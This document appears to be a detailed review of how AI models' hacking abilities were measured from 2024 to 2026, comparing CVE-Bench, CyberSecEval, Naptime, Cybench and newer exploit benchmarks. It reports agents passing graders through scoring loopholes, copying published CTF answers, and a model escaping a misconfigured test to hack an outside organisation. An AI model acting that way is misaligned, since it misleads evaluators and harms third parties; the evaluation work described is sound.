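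The dispute was partly over which question to ask, since the Illinois group made a claim about capability and Rohlf cared more about marginal uplift. He liked to remind colleagues to separate what AI can do from what only AI can do. The group did compare GPT-4 with scanners in the one-day paper, but ZAP and Metasploit were a weak baseline. Fang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not run these tools on several of the targets, and that neither tool exploits vulnerabilities autonomously. They also estimated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. They based the human figure on an assumed half hour of work at $50 an hour, without timing an expert on these targets.

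### A public benchmark

In March 2025 the group released *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that anyone can download and run. *CVE-Bench* contains 40 vulnerabilities in open-source web applications, all rated critical, the highest level of severity. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, contributed to the work. The researchers considered only CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, which left them less room to pick convenient targets, although they again dropped any they could not reproduce. For each vulnerability they wrote or reproduced a working exploit to prove the task was possible. Setting up one application and its exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours.

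An agent passes a task if it achieves any of eight goals, such as taking the site offline, stealing data from its database or logging in as the administrator. The agent gets the CVE description in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in three scaffolds, with five attempts at each task. One scaffold was the group's own team of agents, to which they had added sqlmap.

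The paper's results section gives best scores of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but its introduction gives 13% as the best one-day score. In either case, the agents failed on at least three-quarters of the tasks.

These scores support two of Rohlf's objections. The team of agents exploited 53% of its targets in 2024 but at most 13% in the zero-day setting of CVE-Bench, even with a newer model and an extra tool. That drop is too large to be due to chance, so the 2024 targets were probably relatively easy. The results also support his point about existing tools. Database theft made up 68% of the team's zero-day successes, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to sqlmap. In one case, the agents wrote 12 attacks of their own, which all failed, and then extracted the data by running sqlmap.

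The description also made less difference than it had in 2024. AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, did better without it. The researchers found in the logs that AutoGPT sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one described, which CVE-Bench counts as a success. In 2024 the researchers had checked whether the agent exploited the specific vulnerability they had chosen, so the drop from 87% to 7% may partly reflect that stricter rule.

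### Two errors in the scoring

The 2024 papers relied on people to judge whether an attack had worked, at least for the real vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench uses a scoring program, which makes the test easy to rerun but leaves room for errors in the program. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports two such errors. It uses CVE-Bench as a case study for the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the researchers' list of common faults in tests of AI agents. Several of the researchers had built CVE-Bench, and four others worked at UK AISI.

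The larger error involved a form of SQL injection in which the attacker cannot see the database's answers. The attacker uses a command called SLEEP to make the database pause if a guess is correct, then measures how long the website takes to respond. The scoring program looked for SLEEP in the database's log but did not check whether the database had paused, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, equivalent to 13 of 40 tasks. That is more than the best score in the original paper, so the researchers must have measured the inflation on different runs.

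The other error affected tasks in which the agent must trick a website's server into contacting a forbidden address. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing, and found that an agent could contact the address directly because both were on the same network. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

### The scores in 2026

*CyberEvolver* (2026), by Fan, Li and colleagues at Fudan University, partly tests the claim that teams of agents do better. It ran the Illinois team scaffold with four newer models from Chinese developers on a later version of CVE-Bench, so it did not reproduce the 2024 experiment. In the zero-day setting, the team exploited between 17.5% and 35% of the vulnerabilities in four attempts. With every model, it exploited 1.2 to 1.8 times as many as a simple single agent, compared with 2.7 times in the 2024 paper. The team had no consistent advantage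 when the agents were given a description of the vulnerability. That fits the Illinois group's theory that a team helps mainly with exploring a website, but the team may also have used more computing power than the single agent.

The team's zero-day scores were also higher than in 2025, when it scored at most 13% with GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues did slightly better with their own system, which rewrites its scaffold after each failure. In up to 16 attempts, the system exploited 25% to 37.5% of the vulnerabilities in the zero-day setting and 32.5% to 45% in the one-day setting.

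Two things complicate the comparison with 2025. The newer tests used version 2.1 of the benchmark, whose tasks or scoring may differ from the original's. The vulnerabilities also became public in mid-2024, so the newer models' training data may include descriptions of them and their exploits. Rohlf's objection would then apply again, except that the exploits would come from training data instead of a search.

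The rise is therefore only moderate evidence that newer models are better at exploiting web vulnerabilities without a description of them. Results on harder targets are clearer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. In April 2024, Rohlf saw little evidence that the models of the time could exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. That is no longer true of current models.

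The later scores cannot show whether GPT-4 wrote its own exploits in 2024 or adapted ones it found online, because newer models would have improved either way. To find out, someone would have to run the original agent on the original 15 one-day vulnerabilities with web search turned off, using the prompts that OpenAI asked the group not to publish.

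## Meta's low-uplift findings and Google's retest

While the Illinois group was reporting that GPT-4 could hack on its own, Meta was testing Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024 with open weights, which anyone could download and modify. Meta found little cause for alarm. But Google researchers reran some of Meta's tests on other companies' models with better tools and got far higher scores. The models are now obsolete, but the retest is an unusually clear example of how much a test's design can lower a score.

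### What CyberSecEval measured

Meta published its tests as a series of benchmarks called CyberSecEval. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) tested how easily attackers could turn a model against its users, and how well models could exploit flawed software. For the exploitation tests, they wrote code that generates programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw, and asked the model for an input that would trigger the flaw. Some flaws were buffer overflows, in which an input runs past the memory set aside for it. Others involved SQL injection, logic errors or more varied kinds of memory corruption.

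The generator produced new programs, so a model could not simply have memorised the answers. The generator also produced a working solution to each random task, which proved that the task could be solved. Most models did not fully solve the tasks, though models that were better at coding scored higher. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that more research was needed before models could write exploits on their own, but warned that this ability might grow with general coding skill.

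Three months later, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) assessed eight risks from Llama 3 and its competitors. It reused the exploitation tasks, on which Llama 3 405B, the largest model, beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 22%. It also added two tests closer to real hacking: a study with human volunteers and a simulated ransomware attack.

### The volunteer study

The volunteers were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each had an hour to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour to break into a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model had no safeguards, but it was only a chatbot, so volunteers had to copy text between it and their hacking tools. Both machines were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a hacking practice service.

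Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases: scanning the target, finding a possible way in, getting in, and taking full control. Of 124 possible phases in each hour, the novices completed 32 without the model and 39 with it, or 22% more. When they reached the same phase in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster on average with the model. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model.

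Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. If the model had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one for novices would occur by chance about a third of the time.

This result only loosely limits how large the uplift could be. A rough calculation that treats each completed phase as an independent event puts the true effect on novices between about a quarter fewer phases and almost twice as many. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their design could detect only large effects. They still called the uplift "negligible" in the main text, but wrote more cautiously in the appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or bias had caused the difference.

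The results are also uncertain because everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Practice could have made the model look more useful than it was, though some volunteers may have been short of time by the second hour, which would have made it look less useful. Half of each group attacked the machines in the opposite order, which helps offset any difference in difficulty between them.

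The volunteers' opinions were more favourable than their results. Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But people who rated it highly were barely more likely to have worked faster with it, so these opinions are poor evidence of uplift.

### The autonomous attack

For the ransomware simulation, Wan and colleagues gave each model a Linux machine with standard hacking tools and told it to attack a Windows server. The models worked in a simple scaffold for 100 turns. The prompt included five leaked username and password pairs, one of which was genuine, and another account on the server had an easily guessed password.

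The attack had four stages:

1. In reconnaissance, the models did well at finding open ports and the services running on them.
2. In vulnerability identification, they sometimes spotted a weakness but struggled to choose the right technique for using it.
3. In exploitation, every attempt failed.
4. In the final stage, they showed no ability to keep access to the server or damage it.

The main text gives these results for 85 runs of "the model", but the appendix shows that only 43 of the runs used Llama 3 (23 with the 405B version and 20 with the 70B version). The other 42 used GPT-4 Turbo or Qwen2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model. The appendix also records some partial successes. Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo both moved data around the network, which Meta counted as part of a later stage. No model completed any of the tasks that Meta rated high-risk.

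Meta concluded that the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 was "low given its very limited assessed capabilities". It described any benefit to novices as "marginal and inconsistent" and judged the overall risks comparable to those of other leading models.

### How much of the contrast with the academics remains

The Illinois group's April paper reported that GPT-4 exploited 87% of its targets. The paper's tests had little in common with Meta's, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

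| | Illinois one-day test | Meta volunteer study | Meta autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 70B and 405B, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2 72B |
| Attacker | The model alone | A person with a chatbot | The model alone |
| Tools | Browser, command line, code interpreter, web search | Search engine and hacking tools, which only the person could operate | Command line and hacking tools |
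| Targets | 15 known flaws, with descriptions | Two easy practice machines | One Windows server with leaked and weak passwords |
| Attempts | Five per target | One hour per machine | 20 to 23 runs per model |
| Question | Capability | Marginal uplift over a search engine | Capability |

The volunteer study does not contradict the Illinois results, because it measured marginal uplift and they measured capability.

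Meta's autonomous test is a closer match to the Illinois group's work, since both measured what a model could do alone. The choice of model explains little of the difference in results. In Meta's test, GPT-4 Turbo, which the Illinois group used in its June paper, got about as far as Llama 3 405B. The number of attempts also explains little, because Meta gave each model at least 20.

The description of the flaw probably matters more. Without descriptions, the Illinois agent succeeded on only one target in 15. Meta's result is quite consistent with that, since its agents also had to find flaws themselves.

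In the remaining paper, from June, a team of GPT-4 Turbo agents exploited 53% of its targets without descriptions of the vulnerabilities. Those agents had specialist roles and attacked web applications, whereas Meta used a single agent with a plain prompt against Windows. Either the scaffold or the targets could explain the difference, and neither group ran a test to distinguish between the two explanations.

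Academics and Meta agreed about weaker models. All eight open-weight models in the Illinois group's April test failed. In October 2024, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, another test of hacking agents, reported that smaller open-source models had limited offensive ability.

Wan and colleagues cited Rohlf's criticism of the Illinois work. They also thanked him for feedback and guidance throughout their own project, so he was not independent of Meta's study.

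### Google changes the test

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, provided much better evidence about the effect of a scaffold. They compared Meta's original prompt with their own scaffold, Naptime, by running the same models on two of the exploitation tests from CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow and advanced memory corruption.

Meta had concluded from these tests that models "aren’t likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Glazunov and Brand thought the format was unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole program and had to reply immediately with an input that would crash or exploit it. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

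They based Naptime on five principles, drawn from how human researchers work:

- The model gets room to reason at length before it answers.
- It can interact with the program, so it can test a guess and revise it.
- It has specialised tools: a code browser, a debugger for inspecting the running program, and Python for exact calculations.
- Software checks every proposed solution automatically, for example by confirming that the program crashes.
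- The model makes several independent attempts, because in practice it rarely explored more than one idea properly within a single attempt.

The Illinois researchers had noticed the same tendency to stick with one idea, but responded by dividing the work among specialists.

The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model fully solved every task. When a model has 20 attempts, its best answer to each task counts. The memory corruption scores come from Google's corrected version of that test.

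| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
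| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Google advertised an improvement of up to 20 times on buffer overflow, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, but this compares one attempt with ten or more. With equal attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose about 35-fold on a single attempt but only fivefold on 20. These multiples are not very informative because the starting scores were so close to zero. A more informative difference is that every success with Meta's prompt on this test earned only partial credit, even with extra attempts, whereas Naptime brought GPT-4 Turbo to a perfect score.

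The improvement on memory corruption was smaller, and part of it came from detecting successful answers more reliably, not from the models' reasoning. In the original version of the test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 with Meta's prompt. Adding AddressSanitizer, a tool that reliably detects memory errors, doubled this to 0.32, because some answers that had seemed to fail were triggering the flaw. Allowing twenty attempts raised the score to 0.42, and using Naptime raised it to 0.76.

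Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs crashed whenever they read an unexpected character, which made for an unintended easy solution. With this flaw removed, the final score fell to 0.55. On a single attempt at the corrected test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it.

A tester can't correct for poor elicitation by multiplying every score by a standard factor. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on buffer overflow, probably because using several tools in sequence was too hard for it. Small details of the prompt also mattered. Meta's prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

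Naptime is close to a natural experiment on elicitation because the models and tasks stayed the same. But Google changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much each change contributed, such as adding the debugger or giving the models more room to reason.

### In Meta's defence

Most people who used a chatbot in 2024 did not have a scaffold like Naptime, which professional vulnerability researchers had been working on since mid-2023. For measuring how much Llama 3 would help an ordinary would-be hacker, testing a volunteer with a chat window is more realistic than testing an agent with a debugger.

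Google also agreed with Meta that the models' abilities had limited practical significance. Glazunov and Brand called the models' vulnerability research "rather basic" and thought the models would have to improve substantially before they mattered to security researchers' daily work. Every program in the benchmark is small and certain to contain a flaw, while much of the difficulty in real research is deciding where to look.

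This defence works better for the volunteer study than for the autonomous tests. Skilled attackers can build scaffolds, and once somebody shares a good one, less skilled attackers can use it too. Meta could not withdraw Llama 3's weights if that happened. It recommended that companies hosting the model add Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful requests, but someone running a private copy could leave the filter out. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore try to find out what it could do with the best scaffold it is likely to have over its lifetime.

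Wan and colleagues cited Naptime's improvement and acknowledged that skilled users might get further by fine-tuning the model or using a better agent. But a month after Google's results, they still used a single prompt for the exploitation tests and left better scaffolds to future work.

This doesn't prove that Meta underestimated Llama 3, because Google did not test any Llama model and could not get Mistral's open-weight models to work reliably in Naptime. Meta had reasonable evidence that chatting with Llama 3 did not greatly improve people's hacking ability, but much weaker evidence about what the model could do in a scaffold built by an expert.

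### Meta's verdicts in 2026

In April 2026, Meta introduced its current safety framework and began publishing safety reports on its new Muse models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that Muse Spark, the first of these models, posed a "moderate" cyber risk and did not materially change the threat from hacking. Meta based that judgment solely on capability. Muse Spark completed none of ten simulated attacks that required moving between several machines, although it solved many of the individual tasks involved.

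By then, Meta had adopted most of Google's recommendations. It tested Muse Spark on *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 40 hacking puzzles. The model had a command line, Python, about a million tokens and up to 24 hours per attempt, with up to 30 attempts at each puzzle. It solved 65% of the puzzles on an average attempt. Meta also reviewed every successful solution for cheating and rejected a few in which the model had followed solutions published online.

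Irregular also tested Muse Spark, using its own scaffold, and Meta found no significant difference between Irregular's scores and those from Meta's simple agent on the same private tasks. This is weaker evidence than Naptime about the value of scaffolds, because both agents could already use tools. Irregular reported that Muse Spark solved four of the six hard or expert tasks at least once, while the scores in Meta's next full report imply only two. A different number of attempts or a revised set of tasks could explain this small discrepancy.

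Meta was less reassuring about Muse Spark 1.1, released in July. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says Meta could not rule out that the model had reached the "high" threshold for cyber risk without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower". The wording resembles the April verdict, but Meta was now relying on refusals and monitoring to keep the risk down, whereas in April it had considered the model it assessed then too weak to be a serious threat.

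The new model solved 93% of *Cybench* on an average attempt, but it did much worse on harder tests. With two hours per task, it produced working exploits for only 5 of 869 ExploitGym tasks. It completed just one of the ten multi-machine attacks, and only once in 20 attempts. Meta's "high" rating was therefore cautious, and partly reflected the decision to let outside developers build their own agents with the model.

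The *Cybench* results also show how a small token budget can mislead. With fewer than about 30,000 output tokens per attempt, the older Muse Spark scored slightly higher than version 1.1, because the new model reasoned for longer before it found its first solutions. A tester who used so few tokens would have concluded that Meta's models had become slightly worse at hacking between April and July.

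On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cyber test and hacked an outside organisation. The test was a capture-the-flag task with a misconfigured environment, according to a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The senator also questioned how Meta authorises reduced guardrails during testing. One successful attack is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, or of how well the safeguards on the public version work. But it supports Meta's decision not to rule out the "high" threshold.

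## Cybench and other benchmarks that several testers share

Meta, Anthropic, the US AI Safety Institute and the academics who built Cybench all ran the benchmark, sometimes on the same models. Their scores differed, but the tasks were public and mostly the same, so it is possible to work out why.

### How Cybench works

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University released Cybench in August 2024. They took 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For each task, they added a script that solves it, to prove that it can be solved.

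Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its "first solve time", which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure is more objective than expert ratings, but it is noisy because teams differed in size and one competition recorded times only for its top eight teams.

In Cybench's unguided mode, the model gets a short description and some files, and has to find the flag. In guided mode, it first answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag. One task has a login page protected by one-time passwords. In guided mode, the model has to identify the file with the account credentials, the file with the bug, the faulty line of code and an input that would get past it, before giving the flag. In one run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the bug but answered everything else correctly,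 including the flag. It therefore succeeded on the final question and scored 80% on the questions overall.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, giving each one attempt per task. In unguided mode, each attempt ended after 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o solved 12.5%, and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview each solved 10%. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

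A different model led on each of three measures. Two of the three models were OpenAI's: GPT-4o found the most flags in guided mode (17.5%), and o1-preview answered the largest share of the guiding questions (46.8%).

### The joint tests of 2024

Governments began using Cybench within months of its release. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conducted before Anthropic released the model in October. (US AISI, the US AI Safety Institute, is now CAISI.) The two institutes used different hacking tasks. US AISI ran all 40 Cybench tasks ten times each, after fixing bugs in some of them. UK AISI used 47 tasks, 32 of them private and 15 from a public student competition.

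On Cybench, the new Sonnet solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once, and 26.5% of its attempts succeeded. The differences between it and the best older models were smaller than the measurement error. The new Sonnet solved 90% of UK AISI's "technical non-expert" tasks in ten attempts, compared with 82% for the previous Sonnet, and 36% of the "apprentice" tasks, compared with 29%.

A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar test of OpenAI's o1. This time, a different model did better on each institute's tasks. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once, and the new Sonnet solved 35%. On UK AISI's non-expert tasks, o1 solved 79% and Sonnet solved 90%.

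This is barely a disagreement. The two models were four tasks apart on Cybench and about three apart on UK AISI's set, if that set still had 29 non-expert tasks, as it had in November. UK AISI described the models as within the margin of error. The choice of tasks may also have favoured o1 on Cybench, where o1 solved three tasks that no other model solved, all in cryptography. By US AISI's listing, 15 of the 40 Cybench tasks are cryptography puzzles, while UK AISI's nine skill categories don't include cryptography.

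The apprentice-level result is harder to interpret because the report gives two versions of it. In the summary, o1 and Sonnet both score 46%, but in the detailed results o1 scores only 36%. The detailed results also give the number of apprentice tasks as 13, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, so at least one of these figures is probably a mistake.

Neither institute drew a conclusion about safety, and both warn against reading the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release. They also acknowledge that the tests cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so more spending might have raised the scores.

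### Different scores for the same model

Academics and US AISI both tested o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). US AISI and Anthropic tested the October version of Sonnet. In the table, "average" is the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1).

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Effort per task | Scaffold | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 1 attempt, 15 steps | Command line; remembers the last three steps | 17.5% | Agents cannot do difficult tasks, which limits the risk |
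| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | US AISI, December | 40 | 10 attempts, 100 messages | Command line, Python, decompiler; keeps a full record | 26.2% average; 32.5% at least once | No safety verdict |
| o1-preview | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 1 attempt, 15 steps | As for Sonnet, with longer replies allowed | 10% | As for Sonnet |
| o1-preview | US AISI, December | 40 | 10 attempts, 100 messages | As for Sonnet | 25.8% average; 35% at least once | No safety verdict |
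| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | US AISI, November | 40 | 10 attempts, 100 messages | As above | 26.5% average; 32.5% at least once | No clear gain over older models |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | US AISI, December | 40 | 10 attempts, 100 messages | As above | 29.8% average; 35% at least once | No safety verdict |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Anthropic | 34 | Several attempts | Command line, Python, code editor | 41% at least once | Cybench not central to its risk verdict |

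The biggest gap is for o1-preview, which scored two and a half times as high in US AISI's tests. The number of attempts can't explain this, because US AISI's 25.8% is an average over single attempts. The step limit probably explains a good part of it. When US AISI counted only successes within 15 messages, every model's score dropped significantly. But cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the October Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point, so US AISI's limit was probably high enough for that model and scaffold.

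The scaffolds also differed. The Stanford agent could see only its last three steps, so it could lose information it had found early in a long task. US AISI's agent kept a record of every step and had more tools. But richer tools did not help every model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the June Sonnet and GPT-4o a more flexible terminal and three attempts, the share of tasks solved rose from 17.5% to 20% for Sonnet but fell from 17.5% to 10% for GPT-4o.

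The extra effort also overturned the Stanford finding that unguided models seemed unable to solve tasks that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Three months later, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the June Sonnet and o1-preview had each solved a 75-minute task in one of ten attempts. The models had not improved in the meantime, but the testers had given them looser limits.

The difference between Anthropic's 41% and US AISI's 35% for the October Sonnet could come entirely from the number of tasks. In the system card for its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the October Sonnet had solved 14 of 34 tasks. US AISI's December figure is 14 of 40. If the six tasks that Anthropic left out were among the 26 that US AISI's agent never solved, then US AISI's agent also solved 14 of the 34 tasks that Anthropic used.

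Even the same tester can get different scores for the same model. Between November and December, US AISI's average for the October Sonnet rose from 26.5% to 29.8%, and the model's success rate on one puzzle rose from 40% to 70%. US AISI had adjusted its agent in between, mainly to cope with o1, but it made only ten attempts per task, so some of the change is surely chance. A three-point gap between two models on Cybench is therefore weak evidence that one is better at hacking.

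Anthropic also published two different figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system card reports that the model solved 15 of 34 tasks (44%) at least once. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* says it solves about a third within five attempts. The figures could both be correct if the system card allowed more than five attempts, or if the "third" is out of a different number of tasks.

### Why pass@1 and pass@30 are not comparable

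How much a model's score rises with more attempts depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 10 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. Model A always solves the easy tasks and never the hard ones. Model B solves each easy task 70% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time.

| | Easy tasks (10) | Hard tasks (30) | pass@1 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
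| Model B | 70% | 10% | 25% | 97% |

With one attempt per task, each model solves ten tasks on average (for B, 7 easy and 3 hard). With 30 attempts, B has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of solving each hard task at least once, while A still solves only ten tasks. If one developer reported A's pass@30 and another reported B's pass@1, both would publish 25%, and readers would think the models were equally capable.

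A reader also can't convert one measure into the other without the success rate on each task. US AISI published those rates, and they show that real models in 2024 were more like A. Allowing ten attempts raised the October Sonnet's score only from 26.5% to 32.5%.

Developers sometimes combine results from different numbers of attempts in one figure. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones in its private suite, using five attempts for some tasks and 30 for others. Comparing this with the previous Sonnet, which solved 11 easy and 2 medium tasks, is still informative if both models had the same number of attempts at each task, but comparing it with another company's pass@1 would not be.

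### From 10% to 100%

Other testers took up Cybench in 2025. Princeton's agent leaderboard included it, Anthropic gave it a section in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and the academic collection *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reused 35 of its tasks. CAISI used it that September to compare American and Chinese models, and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. OpenAI's system cards instead used a selection of puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, so their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's Cybench scores.

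The benchmark was becoming less reliable by then. Competitors often publish write-ups of CTF puzzles, and an agent with internet access can look them up. CAISI searched its old test records in November 2025 and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task using an answer it found online, and one in which o3 had. Agents had also found a flag left in a configuration file by mistake. Many models tried to guess flags, but none succeeded. The successful cases of cheating are too few to have changed the scores much, but the models involved were among the newest and most capable, so the problem was likely to grow.

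Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that most of the answers would be missing from models' training data. This stopped working as developers trained new models on newer text.

Cybench reached saturation in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 3*, a set of public notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists pass@1 scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks, citing infrastructure limits. A model that solves all 35 is guaranteed only 87.5% on the full set, but even that score would leave little room to tell the best models apart. According to a companion page, the 100% scores are averages over 30 attempts per task for Opus 4.6 and ten for Mythos Preview, so luck had little effect on them.

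In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used a harder set of puzzles, CTF-Archive-Diamond, in place of Cybench, and it still separated the models. Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score on Cybench, scored 46%, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

### CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Much of the debate about the 2026 models relies on three newer benchmarks that use flaws in real software instead of puzzles. All three describe the flaw to the model, so they test whether it can exploit a known flaw. In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well models find flaws in source code.

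| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 old vulnerabilities | 41 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
| The software's standard protections | Less relevant, since a crash is enough | On | Off in the default setting |
| Success | The program crashes, and a patched version does not | Up to 16 capabilities, ending in arbitrary code execution | Arbitrary code execution, using the given flaw |
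| Partial credit | No | Yes | No |

Of these benchmarks, CyberGym requires the least of models. Its check against a patched version of the program is meant to confirm that the model triggered the right flaw. But Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make clear that only that flaw counts, so a model can lose marks for crashing the program in some other way. Anthropic has reported that leading models cause some crash at least 95% of the time. Epoch AI therefore considers CyberGym essentially saturated, even though the published scores are lower.

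ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model much more to work with. According to the instructions in *ExploitBench* (2026), the model gets V8's source code as it was when the flaw existed, the history of changes up to the fix, and several prebuilt versions of the program. It can modify and rebuild the code to study the flaw. The instructions also tell it not to give up.

The model must submit one self-contained script. The grader runs it several times on an unmodified release version of V8, with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on a fixed memory address fails. The capabilities range from reaching the flawed code and reproducing the crash, to reading and writing memory at will, to running any program.

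Partial credit lets evaluators compare models that never finish an exploit, but models with different abilities can get the same average score. A model that reaches 8 of the 16 capabilities on every flaw scores about 50%, and so does a model that achieves arbitrary code execution on half the flaws and nothing on the rest. Only the second model could take over a target, so evaluators should report the number of completed exploits along with the average score. NIST gave both figures when UK AISI and CAISI used the benchmark together in July 2026. In that test, the most capable models averaged 20 complete exploits out of 41.

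*ExploitGym* (2026) describes a broader benchmark and emphasises that testers can switch its defences on or off to measure how much each one hinders a model. To pass, a model has to read a secret string that it could reach only by running its own code, and a second AI model judges whether it used the assigned flaw. Some of the flaws do not allow arbitrary code execution, so the highest achievable score is well below 100%.

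These differences are large enough to reverse how capable a model appears. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, solved nearly all of Cybench but almost none of ExploitGym. A tester who ran only Cybench and another who ran only ExploitGym might have published opposite conclusions about it, even though both had scored it correctly.

### One contractor for every developer

CyScenarioBench, from the testing firm Irregular, avoids several of these problems. Its tasks resemble cyber ranges, and a run counts only if the model completes the whole attack. The tasks are private, so write-ups are much less likely to leak. As Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, the scores are comparable across developers. These are average success rates for a single attempt:

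| Developer | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |

Epoch AI collected the figures from the developers' own publications, except for GPT-5.5's, which comes from OpenAI's system card. Google does not name the benchmark in its report, but Epoch AI identifies it as CyScenarioBench.

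The models at the top of the table clearly differ from those at the bottom, but differences in the middle are less clear. GPT-5.5 faced 11 challenges, each worth about nine points, so its three-point gap behind Mythos Preview is about a third of one challenge. Models that score zero may also differ in ability, because nearly finishing every scenario earns the same score as failing at the first step. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so its score doesn't show how Google's later models compare with Mythos 5.

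Having one contractor helps in ranking models because Irregular can hold the tasks, step limit and number of attempts constant. Much of the confusion over Cybench arose because each tester chose its own.

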